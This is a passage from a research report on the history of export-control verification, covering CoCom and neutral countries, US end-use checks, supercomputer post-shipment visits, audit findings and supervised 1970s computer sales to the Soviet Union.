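American officials could not treat Austria and Finland this way. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955. Finland bordered the Soviet Union, owed it large war reparations until 1952, and sent a fifth to a quarter of its exports to communist countries. Cutting off supplies might have damaged both economies, strengthened their communist parties and pushed the two countries towards the Soviet bloc. CoCom members let them buy what they needed for normal peacetime use, mostly refused to sell them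 munitions, and notified the CoCom secretariat of strategic sales to either country.

To check where the goods went, the Americans set up a screening committee in each capital. The one in Vienna had to pass on American exports to Austria before officials in Washington would license them. The two committees' work depended heavily on personal contacts, and some Austrian and Finnish officials cooperated secretly with the Americans and the British. Jensen-Eriksen found that Finland made no agreement with the United States, official or unofficial. American diplomats instead got to know the Finnish officials and industrialists who mattered, and gradually came to trust them. In early 1950 they told CoCom that they had found no evidence of diversion of American strategic goods from Finland. (They had good sources, but the sources were also the people they were checking on.)

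The Finns agreed to stop re-exports but refused to stop selling their own strategic goods, such as tankers and copper, to the Soviet Union. Washington objected but kept supplying Finland. CoCom dropped many of these goods from the embargo in 1954 and 1958, and by the end of the decade Finnish exports no longer seriously undermined it. Finland thus got the access that verification is supposed to secure by giving assurances only about the goods it imported, largely because the Americans feared the consequences of refusing.

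The Finns also had a commercial reason to keep Western parts out of goods bound for the Soviet Union. They paid for those parts in hard currency, while Moscow paid for the finished goods in clearing roubles, which Finland could not convert. Putting too much Western equipment into a Soviet ship order would have worsened Finland's balance of payments. Finnish interests therefore happened to coincide with American controls, which probably did more for compliance than a committee could.

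Austria's cooperation was less durable. British officials recalled much informal Austrian help during the occupation. But when Austria liberalised its trade in December 1955, its government lost the ability to monitor imports and exports closely. Three years later, the Germans were worried about goods being diverted under genuine Austrian certificates. Finland never liberalised its trade with the Soviet Union in the same way, so Finnish officials could still see what crossed the border.

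Neutral countries kept their Eastern markets while cooperating with the controls. During the Korean War they supplied about half of the goods that non-communist countries sold to communist Europe, and at the end of the decade close to 40 per cent. According to Jensen-Eriksen, this was because their restrictions were looser than those of full members and communist governments seemed to regard them as less dangerous partners. Their share also rose because the members' trade with the bloc had collapsed.

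### Third Country Cooperation

Thirty years later the countries that worried CoCom were mainly in East Asia, where manufacturers had begun to make goods on its lists. Members launched what they first called the Third Country Initiative and later Third Country Cooperation. According to the National Academies, it asked each country to adopt five things:

1. import certificates and delivery verifications that CoCom members could accept;
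2. control over re-exports of controlled goods from CoCom countries;
3. control over exports of the country's own products if they were on CoCom's lists;
4. cooperation with checks before licensing and after shipment;
5. cooperation in enforcement, including the policing of transshipment and free-trade zones.

The third of these made Linder's demand in Bern a standard condition. Members divided the countries among themselves, with one government leading each approach and others supporting it, and a permanent working group followed progress. Some governments were reluctant to begin formal negotiations because they disliked imposing rules on what other states did with goods already in their territory. American officials mostly did not press them, partly because they doubted that their partners would insist on all five elements.

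The United States offered its own reward under Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, which covered countries that agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *National security controls* (2015), the Commerce Department had to treat exports to such a country like exports to a CoCom member. But officials used the benefits as leverage, granting them one at a time as a country made progress on the five elements.

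Several of the benefits were "general licences", standing permissions to export without an application. The dates below are when the US government published each grant, up to the end of 1990.

| What the benefit allowed | Austria | Finland | Singapore | Sweden | Switzerland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying less sensitive controlled goods under a general licence | 1 Dec 1987 | 26 Aug 1987 | 21 Oct 1987 | 17 Jul 1987 | 28 Aug 1987 |
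| Buying any controlled goods under a general licence, for government agencies | 1 Dec 1987 | 15 Nov 1988 | 21 Oct 1987 | 17 Jul 1987 | 28 Aug 1987 |
| The same for other bodies that the government controlled, except for supercomputers | None | 15 Nov 1988 | None | 17 Jul 1987 | 28 Aug 1987 |
| A decision on licence applications in 15 days, or 30 with an extension | 1 Mar 1988 | 26 Aug 1987 | None | None | 28 Aug 1987 |
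| Re-exporting goods below a set technical level to China without American approval | 1 Dec 1987 | 15 Nov 1988 | None | None | 28 Aug 1987 |
| Buying more advanced goods under distribution licences | None | 15 Nov 1988 | None | None | 20 Jun 1986 |
| Buying under a general licence goods that members could sell to the bloc merely by notifying CoCom | None | 11 Jul 1989 | None | None | 11 Jul 1989 |
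| Re-exporting nearly all controlled goods to CoCom members without American approval | None | 7 Jul 1989 | None | None | 7 Jul 1989 |

A ninth benefit, nearly licence-free trade in controlled goods among CoCom members, was still a proposal, and no outside country was eligible for it.

The National Academies judged that only a few of these were worth much. One was the wider distribution licence, which let an American manufacturer ship repeatedly to approved foreign distributors without a separate application for each order. A Swiss dealer in American computers could therefore restock more advanced models about as easily as a dealer in a member country. The re-export exceptions were also valuable. From July 1989, for example, a Finnish company usually no longer needed permission from Washington to resell an American machine in West Germany. The broad general licence in the seventh row removed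 the need for an application for a large class of ordinary high-technology goods.

By that standard, Switzerland and Finland did well, Austria had one valuable benefit and expected the rest by the end of 1990, and Sweden and Singapore had no valuable benefits. A private Swedish company gained less than the three dates in Sweden's column suggest. Two of the benefits applied only to buyers that the government ran or controlled. The third lost nearly all its value in 1988, when Congress extended similar treatment to the non-communist world, including countries that had made no commitments. A private buyer in Singapore was in the same position.

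In any scheme that rewards cooperation with exemptions, the reward shrinks each time the exporting government relaxes its rules for everyone. Congress had also provided for a much larger reward, under which a country with an effective control system could receive American goods with almost no licensing. The standard covered penalties, technical expertise, enforcement officers, documents and exchange of information. By 1991 the executive branch had not certified any country, including CoCom members, as meeting it.

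Switzerland at least had a working control system in return for its benefits. According to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, Swiss officials said they had handled 20,000 licence applications in 1989, fewer than 2,000 of them for the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe. When a sale involved foreign goods or components, they gave copies of the licences, known as "Swiss blues", to any government that asked. The United States asked most often, and its officials could use the copies to compare what the Swiss had approved with what the United States had licensed, without sending anyone to Switzerland. The Swiss admitted past diversions and said they had since tightened enforcement.

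### Hong Kong, Korea and Taiwan

A delegation from the same National Academies panel visited East Asia in February 1990. It found the most thorough controls in Hong Kong, which was still a British colony and had no direct link to CoCom. Hong Kong published CoCom's embargo list as its own control schedule. Officials issued licences for ordinary destinations within three working days and sent applications for proscribed destinations to London.

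In 1988 Hong Kong issued 160,000 import licences and 290,000 export licences. Of the export licences, 9,000 were for China and none were for any other proscribed country. Nearly 70 per cent of the China licences were based on a licence from a CoCom member. About 300 officers checked strategic goods before shipment and when the goods changed hands, and another 200 worked on prosecutions. Their work led to 103 prosecutions from 1985 to 1989, two of which ended in prison sentences.

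At the 1988 volume, that is about one prosecution for every 14,000 export licences and 1,500 licences of both kinds a year for each checking officer. Hong Kong therefore had a real enforcement system, but it was under strain. These figures do not show how much leaked, since a low prosecution rate could mean that traders were honest or that violations went undetected. Deterrence was modest, because a firm convicted of an illegal export kept its right to export. Members of the American chamber of commerce described trading companies that were little more than post office boxes, with false end users, and most thought little could be done about it.

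A large share of the prosecutions concerned computers on their way to Macao, a short boat trip from Hong Kong. Portugal, a CoCom member, administered Macao, but the territory had no export controls, and traffic passed freely from there into China. Hong Kong's tight controls probably shifted some of the trade to Macao. Hong Kong also provides little evidence about the power of 5(k) benefits, because its controls came from British rule and it does not appear among the countries that received benefits.

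South Korea signed a memorandum with the United States in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989. The first two benefits, general licences for government buyers and faster processing, were not due until late 1990. Taiwan was further behind. Its officials said they were ready for an agreement with Washington, but Taiwan had no control list yet, little experience of customs enforcement, and several bills still to pass.

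Taiwan and South Korea had both drawn up thorough plans, but the delegation saw little sign that anyone was carrying them out. Officials in both countries insisted that their industries made nothing sophisticated enough to control, which was hard to believe of Taiwan. It exported $5.2 billion worth of computers in 1989, its largest computer maker was already selling machines with the 386 processor, which CoCom still controlled, and the government planned to increase computer exports to Eastern Europe. Korean officials also saw Eastern Europe as a new market. By controlling domestic products, both countries would have lost sales in exchange for easier access to American goods, and they could already buy much of what they needed from Japan.

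The delegation's evidence is limited because it spent a short time in each place and relied on officials, embassies and business groups. People in every country told it that the diversions were all happening somewhere else. But the delegation could check for itself whether the controlled computers were on sale, and it found them nearly everywhere.

### What refusing cost

The National Academies concluded that CoCom as a whole gave third countries no economic benefit for cooperating and imposed no real penalty for refusing. Interviews from 1990 support this conclusion. Japan issued about 30,000 export licences a year for South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, roughly 40 per cent of its total, and its trade ministry preferred not to make agreements with them like those under section 5(k). Belgium used import certificates for third countries, but its officials found it hard to justify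 controls on them when many other members had none. British officials thought some effort was better than nothing, and suspected other members of allowing controlled technology to be re-exported. Most members lacked the staff to treat one non-communist destination differently from another.

Adopting all five elements would not have made it easier for a Taiwanese factory to buy a controlled machine tool in Japan, because the American benefits mainly lifted burdens that only the United States imposed.

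Still, the conclusion describes CoCom as a whole in 1990, after Congress had relaxed many American controls. The United States could still pressure a buyer on its own when only American firms made the goods, as Sweden and Switzerland had found in 1951. Britain and France were already content with the Swiss offer, but American pressure succeeded without their support because Swiss industry could not get what it needed elsewhere. Withholding supplies worked, with or without its allies, when the United States dominated the market for the goods, but by the late 1980s it dominated far fewer markets.

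### Pressure and shared fear

Jensen-Eriksen's simplest explanation for the neutrals' cooperation is that the Americans would otherwise have retaliated. Some neutrals saw the embargo as a quarrel within the West, with Washington as the threat to their interests. But many also feared the Soviet Union. A British diplomat, E. A. W. Bullock, thought the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians" as well as determined to protect their trade with the West. Finnish business owners, including those who sold heavily to Moscow, were mostly strong anti-communists. They funded anti-communist politics at home, and cooperating with the embargo let them show that they belonged to the West. Irish politicians could show the same thing with almost no sacrifice, since Ireland hardly traded with the Soviet bloc.

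The order of events helps separate the two motives. Sweden promised to stop re-exports in October 1950, but limited its own strategic exports only after the Americans had begun to delay supplies. The Swiss accepted the blue certificate and a freeze on exports, but made deeper cuts only after Linder refused to support their licences. Finland controlled re-exports but never gave up its own sales. Stopping re-exports cost these countries little and fitted their own politics, so shared fear, reinforced by their dependence on Western goods, may largely explain why they did it. Sweden and Switzerland would probably not have restricted their own industries as far as they did without pressure.

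It is harder to tell why the Swiss kept restricting exports after they ended the Hotz-Linder agreement, so strictly that the Soviets complained. The Swiss may have acted from conviction, but their traders still feared American countermeasures and were losing interest in Eastern European goods and in dealing with Soviet trade officials. The reasons for SKF's zeal are equally unclear, because Washington had singled the company out and it had good reason to be careful.

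Staying outside CoCom made the neutrals easier to pressure. As a member, Denmark could join other small members in blocking American proposals, while Sweden had to prove its reliability repeatedly and alone. Sweden even reported to CoCom on its strategic exports to Finland. The Danes and Norwegians passed the Swedes information about CoCom's discussions, and the Swedes and the Swiss consulted each other, but the neutrals never bargained as a group.

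In East Asia, shared fear of Moscow mattered less, at least by 1990. South Korean officials feared North Korea and wanted better relations with the Soviet Union so that it would reduce its support for the North. They told the delegation that they would rather join CoCom than sign a memorandum with the United States. As a member, South Korea could argue for decontrol of the goods it wanted to sell, gain recognition as an advanced country, and press all of CoCom to proscribe North Korea.

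## Inspections before and after shipment

Under Third Country Cooperation, governments were asked to cooperate with checks on their own companies before a licence was granted and after delivery. An exporting government that uses certificates relies on foreign officials to question the buyer, while inspections by its own people give better evidence but are more intrusive. Officials carry out a pre-licence check, mostly of the buyer, while deciding on a sale. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery and also covers the goods. The US Commerce Department calls both end-use checks.

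### How a check works

Suppose an American company applies to sell infrared cameras to a distributor in Malaysia, which plans to resell them to electricity companies for inspecting power lines. Soldiers can use the same cameras to watch enemy troops. The Commerce Department sends the application to the Defense, State and Energy departments. If any of them doubts that the distributor is a genuine business with genuine customers, Commerce can ask for a pre-licence check. An American official, often from the embassy, visits the distributor and asks about its business. The government then refuses the licence, grants it, or grants it with conditions, such as a ban on military customers.

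The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps of a post-shipment verification. BIS analysts search shipping data, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and a supervisor approves their choices. The analysts notify the foreign government or the company, and try to obtain the licence with its conditions, the invoice or bill of lading, and a description or photograph of the goods. An officer arranges the visit with the embassy, then goes to the final destination, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings.

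| Rating | What the officer found | What should follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and American rules require | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | Signs of a breach, such as unauthorised use or diversion | BIS puts the company on a confidential watch list and opens a lead for investigators |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish the check, for example because the company refused access or had no office at its address | BIS puts the company on the watch list, and may add it to the public Unverified List, which warns exporters to take extra care |

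Officers have little power during a visit. Commerce's special agents can make arrests and seize goods in the United States, but GAO noted in 2004 that they could not conduct investigations while making checks abroad. They see only what the company and its government agree to show them. A company's main reason to cooperate is that it will probably want another licence.

That incentive was fairly weak in the early 2000s. A company with an unfavourable rating could still get licences, and a senior Commerce official told GAO that such a rating was the opinion of two individuals, whereas a licensing decision was agreed between agencies. In three years, 81 unfavourable checks worldwide put 53 companies on the watch list. The list was secret, so it could help licensing officers but could hardly deter buyers. Commerce officials also said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment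 check. The department replied to GAO that the checks did affect licensing, and cited a recent refusal to a buyer whom inspectors had found diverting crime-control equipment to China.

### From embassy officers to three programmes

In the 1950s diplomats made these inquiries. By 1955, according to the CFEP Drafting Group, each of the principal American posts abroad had an economic defense officer, and a group of agencies in Washington coordinated work on diversion. Embassies used the Commerce Department's watch list to identify firms that deserved more than routine attention. In some countries the officers could talk only to the foreign ministry, which might politely tell them that cases involving non-American goods did not concern them. The Drafting Group wanted other governments to do more of this work themselves, so that the United States could give up its unpopular role as policeman.

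The later programmes differ mainly in what the United States is selling and who has agreed to the inspection.

The State Department licenses arms that American companies sell abroad, and has checked them under its Blue Lantern programme since 1990. Embassy staff make most of the visits. Checks can take place before the department issues a licence, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. Fewer than a third of the cases that the department closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a law firm's summary of the department's annual report. That is a high rate for a licensed trade, but the department picks out suspicious transactions to check, so the rate is a poor guide to arms exports in general.

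The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers arms that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. The receiving government agrees to American monitoring as a term of the transfer. American military staff at the embassy make routine checks on most equipment and count particularly sensitive items, such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, by serial number.

Commerce's checks on dual-use goods have a weaker basis. The buyer is usually a private company that has a contract with the seller but no agreement with the US government, and it may not know the conditions of the export license. When GAO's auditors spoke with 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, only five had a copy of the conditions. Several Indian companies thought that "conditions" meant the terms of sale, and one produced its sales contract. When an inspector finds such a company breaking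 a condition, the cause may be a misunderstanding.

The three departments had made too few visits to judge how well buyers of the most sensitive goods were following the conditions. In January 2004 GAO therefore told all three to assess their transfers of cruise missiles, drones and related technology. BIS then began a review of certain goods in this group, with largely favourable results.

### Computers at Arzamas-16 and the 1998 rule

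In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed its controls on high-performance computers and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained 50 countries that raised military or proliferation concerns, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers in tier 3 could have a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. GAO explained in 1998 that the exporter had to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military. A senator said at a hearing that year that the change had cut the number of individual licences for supercomputers by almost 90 per cent.

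American companies had also applied in 1996 for licences to sell computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, stating that the machines were for modelling groundwater. Officials withheld approval because the laboratories might have used the computers for weapons work. In October 1997 the *New York Times* reported that a laboratory in the closed city of Arzamas-16 had acquired 16 IBM supercomputers anyway.

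Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997) reports that James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, believed these were the computers Washington had refused to license and that they were "precisely where we did not want them to be". A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry replied that the ministry had bought them through the usual channels without breaking American rules. IBM had tried to recall the machines, but the overseas reseller refused to cooperate, and IBM ended the relationship. Rubin also suggested that Russia might be able to keep the computers if it could show that their use was not military. American inspectors would presumably have had to examine the work of a nuclear weapons laboratory to verify this.

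Congress responded within weeks. President Clinton signed the new rules on 18 November 1997 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, despite two earlier veto threats. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), the act made three changes:

- Exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country without a licence, and several agencies then had ten days to object.
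- Congress got 120 days to review any change to the list of countries and 180 days for any change to the threshold.
- The Commerce Department had to verify, after shipment, the location and use of every American computer above 2,000 MTOPS in tier 3.

The last of these was unusual, because inspectors normally choose which shipments to visit. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary for export controls, called the requirements "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally". He said they would waste scarce verification resources and help foreign computer makers. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998), which later became BIS, put them into effect on 3 February. In India, Ahmed and Mazumdar's *US Security Clampdown A Virus For Computer Majors* predicted that the rule would hurt sales by Silicon Graphics, IBM and Digital.

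GAO found that between November 1997 and November 1998, the first year, American companies exported 390 computers that needed a visit, and Commerce completed 104 visits.

| Country | Computers exported | Visited | Share visited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
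| Other tier 3 countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, inspectors reached about half the computers in the first year, a respectable result for a handful of two-person teams and some embassy staff. Their detailed checklist required them to record the serial number and any upgrade, find out who could use the machine remotely and why, look for signs of military ownership, and consider whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. All 104 visits had favourable results. A further check, on the two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user, was still unfinished.

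The advance notices had a larger effect on what buyers received. Exporters submitted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, nine of which were incomplete. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and objected to 101, mostly because the buyer might have military or weapons connections. Those 101 sales then needed licences, and officials approved 16, refused six and returned 79 applications without a decision. A returned application blocked the sale at least temporarily, although some customers had cancelled their orders and some exporters had switched to a less powerful machine. Nine of the 101 buyers had previously received American computers without a licence. GAO saw this as evidence that the review was identifying suspect buyers, while Commerce pointed out that these buyers accounted for a very small share of earlier sales.

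The 1996 rules already let most civilian buyers purchase computers without a licence, so the visits added a burden without giving them new access. The 16 approved licences are a better example of verification making sales possible. Officials had objected to those sales, then allowed them on condition that the buyer followed a security plan, nobody moved the computer without Commerce's approval, and the exporter confirmed its delivery and installation.

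Commerce complained that the visits took staff away from investigations, but when GAO asked for examples of other checks that had been skipped as a result, the department could not give any. Commerce also objected that computers were becoming faster and cheaper so quickly that visiting every one above a fixed speed would soon be impossible. The administration raised the threshold for advance notice to 6,500 MTOPS from January 2000, but visits were still required starting at 2,000. Inspectors therefore had to visit computers that a civilian buyer could get without any notice to the government. By 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance called for exporters to file post-shipment reports on licensed computers in tier 3 only above 190,000 MTOPS.

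### Visits in China

China accounted for two-thirds of the computers that inspectors had not visited. Until June 1998 its government did not allow post-shipment checks at all, on grounds of sovereignty. That month the Commerce Department and China's foreign trade ministry signed a memorandum of understanding, which was not legally binding. GAO described China's reading of its terms to the Senate in 2000:

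- China could turn down any American request for a check.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check.
- American embassy staff could attend only if the Chinese government invited them.
- China would decide when a check took place.
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

Yugoslavia had also kept control of inspections, but it had promised to carry them out on request, while China promised only to consider requests. Under the six-month limit, a buyer could move a computer in the seventh month without risking a visit.

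Even this arrangement did not cover most of the computers. Of the 190 that inspectors had not visited, 105 had left the United States before the memorandum, and China would not apply it to them. Another 82 left later but without a Chinese end-user certificate, a government document that the arrangement required. Commerce considered it futile to ask to see these machines. The United States was partly responsible, since it had agreed to the certificate in June 1998 but did not require exporters to obtain one until February 1999.

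Some members of Congress wanted to make access for inspectors a condition of trade. According to National Journal, a committee under Representative Christopher Cox proposed in 1999 to deny computer licences, or lower the permitted speed, unless China accepted verification that included unannounced American inspections. Representative Duncan Hunter introduced the *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999*, which would have stopped computer exports to certain countries until the provisions of the 1998 defence act had been met.

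In 2003 China still required American officials to follow set protocols, and Commerce officials said it also limited the number of checks each year. Other governments were more accommodating. Russia did not require notice of visits, though some state bodies wanted advance clearance. Hong Kong let American officials check whatever they wished without telling the authorities. India had refused access to some sites, but in May 2003 it let agents into every facility they asked to see.

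That September, a Chinese official told GAO that a new arrangement under negotiation would widen the range of goods open to checks. The two governments concluded this end-use visit understanding in April 2004, but American officers still had to go through the Chinese commerce ministry, which could delay a visit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would begin to put the company concerned on the Unverified List. After another 60 days it could begin to move the company to the Entity List, which brings much tighter licensing.

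Post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, before falling to 174 in fiscal 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The new policy probably explains much of the increase, since fiscal 2023 began in the same month. But the figures do not separate Hong Kong from the mainland, and pandemic restrictions had limited travel before then. If the policy was the main cause, China set aside its sovereignty objections when its companies risked losing supplies, much as the Swiss accepted export cuts in 1951.

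### What the auditors found

Four audits, over 27 years, give results for Commerce's checks:

| Audit | What the auditors examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAO, 1999 | 390 computers that needed a visit | 104 visited, all favourable; 286 not completed, including two under investigation for diversion |
| GAO, 2004 | 428 checks in countries of concern, fiscal 2000 to 2002 | 82 per cent favourable |
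| Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, May 2026 | 676 checks related mainly to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2022 and 2023 | 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable, 94 unverified |
| Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, June 2026 | 642 checks for China and Hong Kong, fiscal 2020 to 2024 | 99 still open, of which officers had never carried out 23 |

GAO's 2004 audit examined the visits in the most detail. Its staff read reports on all 428 checks, surveyed the agents who had made them (26 of 35 replied), and watched a team at work in Russia. The checks covered about 6 per cent of the 7,680 licences that Commerce had approved for 14 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia.

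Agents gave 62 of the favourable ratings without seeing the goods. Excluding those, they saw the goods and were satisfied in only about two-thirds of the 428 checks. About a quarter of the visits were to an importer instead of the company using the goods, as would happen if an officer stopped at the Malaysian distributor's office. In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were out in the field, and the agents gave a favourable rating on the company's word. Commerce agreed that some of these ratings were wrong and said that under new rules such a check would not count as favourable.

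Agents' ability to judge how goods were being used depended on the goods and on the agents' training. More than three-quarters of those who replied had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security or several other fields, which together accounted for 89 per cent of the checks. Agents often asked a company whether it was following the conditions instead of checking for themselves. Nine of the 25 companies said the visitors had neither asked about conditions nor tried to verify them. Commerce introduced a one-day training course in late 2003, but by December only two agents had taken it.

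About two-thirds of the agents said it was easy to check the conditions on digital computers, but officials at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing. The agents may have been thinking of conditions that a visitor can see, such as a ban on connecting the machine to an outside network. To learn which programs a computer had run, experts would have to study its internal data, which GAO described as costly and intrusive. The government instead relied largely on exporters to monitor use, although they had an interest in keeping their customers. Inspectors at AI data centres would have the same difficulty finding out which programs the computers had run.

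Engineers could check the use of some other equipment quite well. In February 2003 Commerce assembled a team of engineers from its own staff and the Defense Department to inspect chipmaking tools in China. They spent a day learning about the tools and the signs of misuse, then examined the equipment and concluded that the company was complying. Licences for such tools may limit how small the features on the chips can be, and an engineer has some chance of judging feature size from the machine. But sending two engineers from two departments cost far more than sending one agent with a checklist, and Commerce had many more licences to check.

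Commerce thought GAO was expecting too much. It said a visit could confirm delivery and use at one point but could not guarantee what the buyer would do afterwards, and that prosecutions, licence histories and contact with industry covered much of what visits could not. This is a reasonable defence of making visits, but it also means that a favourable rating should carry little weight when the buyer will own the machine for ten years.

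The two audits of 2026 found more problems with record-keeping and follow-up than with the checks themselves. In the Russia review, BIS had not kept supporting documents in its main system for 111 of the 157 checks that auditors examined closely. Its staff later supplied documents for most of them, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the report of the visit. Of the 94 companies or transactions that officers could not verify, 15 were never added to the watch list. Another 23 were added after more than a year, the slowest after 706 days. BIS blamed the delays on heavy workloads as sanctions on Russia increased.

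In the China review, 76 checks remained open although officers had made most of the visits, and half of the open checks were more than a year old. Analysts are supposed to submit favourable results within ten days and other results within five. Because of the delays, BIS had not put the companies in 13 failed checks on its watch list. Its computer system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each check, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS agreed to improve its oversight.

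These lapses are more serious than they look from the numbers alone, because an inspector's only real sanction is the effect of a bad rating on later licences. A company that refuses a visit and does not appear on the watch list faces no penalty.

### How many checks, and how many inspectors

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its latest *Annual Report to Congress*, up from an average of about 1,500 a year in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Of these, 54 were pre-licence checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made fewer than one pre-licence check for every 500 applications. Officers who find a front company before the sale can stop the goods from leaving, but after shipment they can mostly affect only later sales. Post-shipment checks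 do, however, also cover goods that needed no licence.

Permanent officers abroad made about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks. In 2003 the department had such officers only in Beijing and Dubai, with three more posts planned. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations, while two agents travelled from the United States to cover countries outside the officers' regions. If the number of officers had not changed much by 2025, each would have made roughly 140 checks that year, or nearly three a week, as well as arranging the visits, travelling to them and writing them up.

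The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will probably have more officers soon, since Congress has provided money to hire them and BIS reports a large increase in enforcement staff in 2026. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau requested $239 million for the defence-related part of its work, about twice the fiscal 2024 level, and named end-use checks as a critical element. But BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Officials told GAO that uncertain funding discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual budget.

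BIS and its auditors disagree about how many checks would be enough. The auditors noted that post-shipment verifications covered about seven in every 100,000 exports to China and Hong Kong over the five years. BIS replied to a similar comparison in the Russia audit that most American exports, such as farm products, lie outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk. That objection is fair. The 6 per cent of licences that GAO measured in 2004 is more meaningful, though it covered only licensed goods and selected countries.

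BIS also argued that the checks were detecting problems, since nearly 20 per cent of the Russia-related ones had unfavourable results. That rate suggests that analysts were finding suspicious buyers, but it is weak evidence of how much got through, because the eight analysts chose shipments in different ways. One searched a year of transactions, another searched five, and none made a formal risk assessment. The auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that a target would push officers to rush. The auditors answered that BIS already set annual targets for end-use checks in its performance plan.

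## Computers sold to the Soviet bloc under supervision

In the 1970s the American and British governments tried supervising a few machines more closely than an export control officer can, since an officer who makes three visits a week sees most machines once, and briefly. They let Western companies sell large computers to the Soviet Union on condition that the sellers' engineers stayed with the machines for years and reported on how the buyers used them.

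The CIA estimated that Soviet factories built 800 computers in 1970, while American companies built 16,000. Officials compared machines by processing data rate, a rough measure of how many millions of bits a computer could handle each second. The largest Soviet model, the BESM-6, had a rate of 13, while the IBM 370/158, a large commercial machine, had a rate of 44. A computer that booked flights could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes, so until 1971 CoCom's members withheld the big ones. (These figures come from the historian Mario Daniels, whose article *Safeguarding Détente* the German academic exchange service, DAAD (2024), has reprinted.)

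### Two British computers for Serpukhov

The Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow, had the world's largest proton synchrotron, a particle accelerator. The institute wanted two 1906A computers from Britain's International Computers Limited (ICL) for its research. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, valued the order at over £5 million in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard 1971). Soviet officials were even keener on a faster machine, the CDC 6600 from the American company Control Data.

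American officials feared that someone would use the physicists' computers for nuclear test calculations. In November 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission drew up the first list of safeguards for such a sale, but the agencies could not agree whether the safeguards would work. The United States refused Control Data a licence in the summer of 1970 and vetoed ICL's sale in CoCom that November.

The veto rested on the American components in ICL's machines, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British export controls. British firms suspected commercial motives. When ICL was pursuing other Soviet orders in 1969, its chairman warned a minister that if IBM heard of them it would "pull every string in Washington" to delay the licences. ICL's managing director told a parliamentary committee that Soviet customers often insisted on items the embargo did not permit, so the company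 was often unsure whether it had won an order. (The press report is in a CIA file, *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971).)

Heath raised the case with President Nixon in December 1970. The State Department favoured a sale with safeguards, while the Defense Department opposed any sale. Experts consulted by the White House thought that a diversion would be worth the trouble to the Soviets only if it took at least about a quarter of the computers' capacity for two years or more, and that foreign specialists working at the institute would probably notice a diversion that large. Nixon approved the sale in May 1971, provided that Britain put the safeguards into effect. Washington also wanted British support for "tight controls" on computers in the next review of CoCom's lists.

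ICL kept engineers at the site, and the safeguards cost the company £60,000 to £80,000 a year, between 1 and 2 per cent of the sale price. The case is unusually good evidence that verification widened access, because the same buyer had been refused the same machines six months earlier. The safeguards were not the only reason for the approval, since officials had discussed similar ones before both refusals and Heath's appeal reopened the case. But Nixon made the safeguards a condition of the sale, and without them the Defense Department's objections would have been harder to overrule.

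The Soviet side accepted the terms "without demur", as a journalist wrote in 1974. This surprised Daniels, because Moscow refused to let international nuclear inspectors into the country until 1986. The computer safeguards were terms in a sales contract, carried out mostly by the supplier's engineers, whom the buyer needed anyway.

### The presidential decision of 1974

In March 1974 Nixon turned the Serpukhov approach into a general policy. The text, signed by Henry Kissinger, is in a later CIA file, *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). It raised the processing data rate up to which communist countries could buy computers fairly easily from 8 to 32 million bits per second. Under the new limit, CoCom would automatically approve a sale after 28 days if:

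- the exporting government vouched for the user and the use;
- the seller visited the computer every month, or every quarter for smaller machines, and reported on its use;
- the buyer signed a statement promising peaceful use, access to the site and notice of any significant change.

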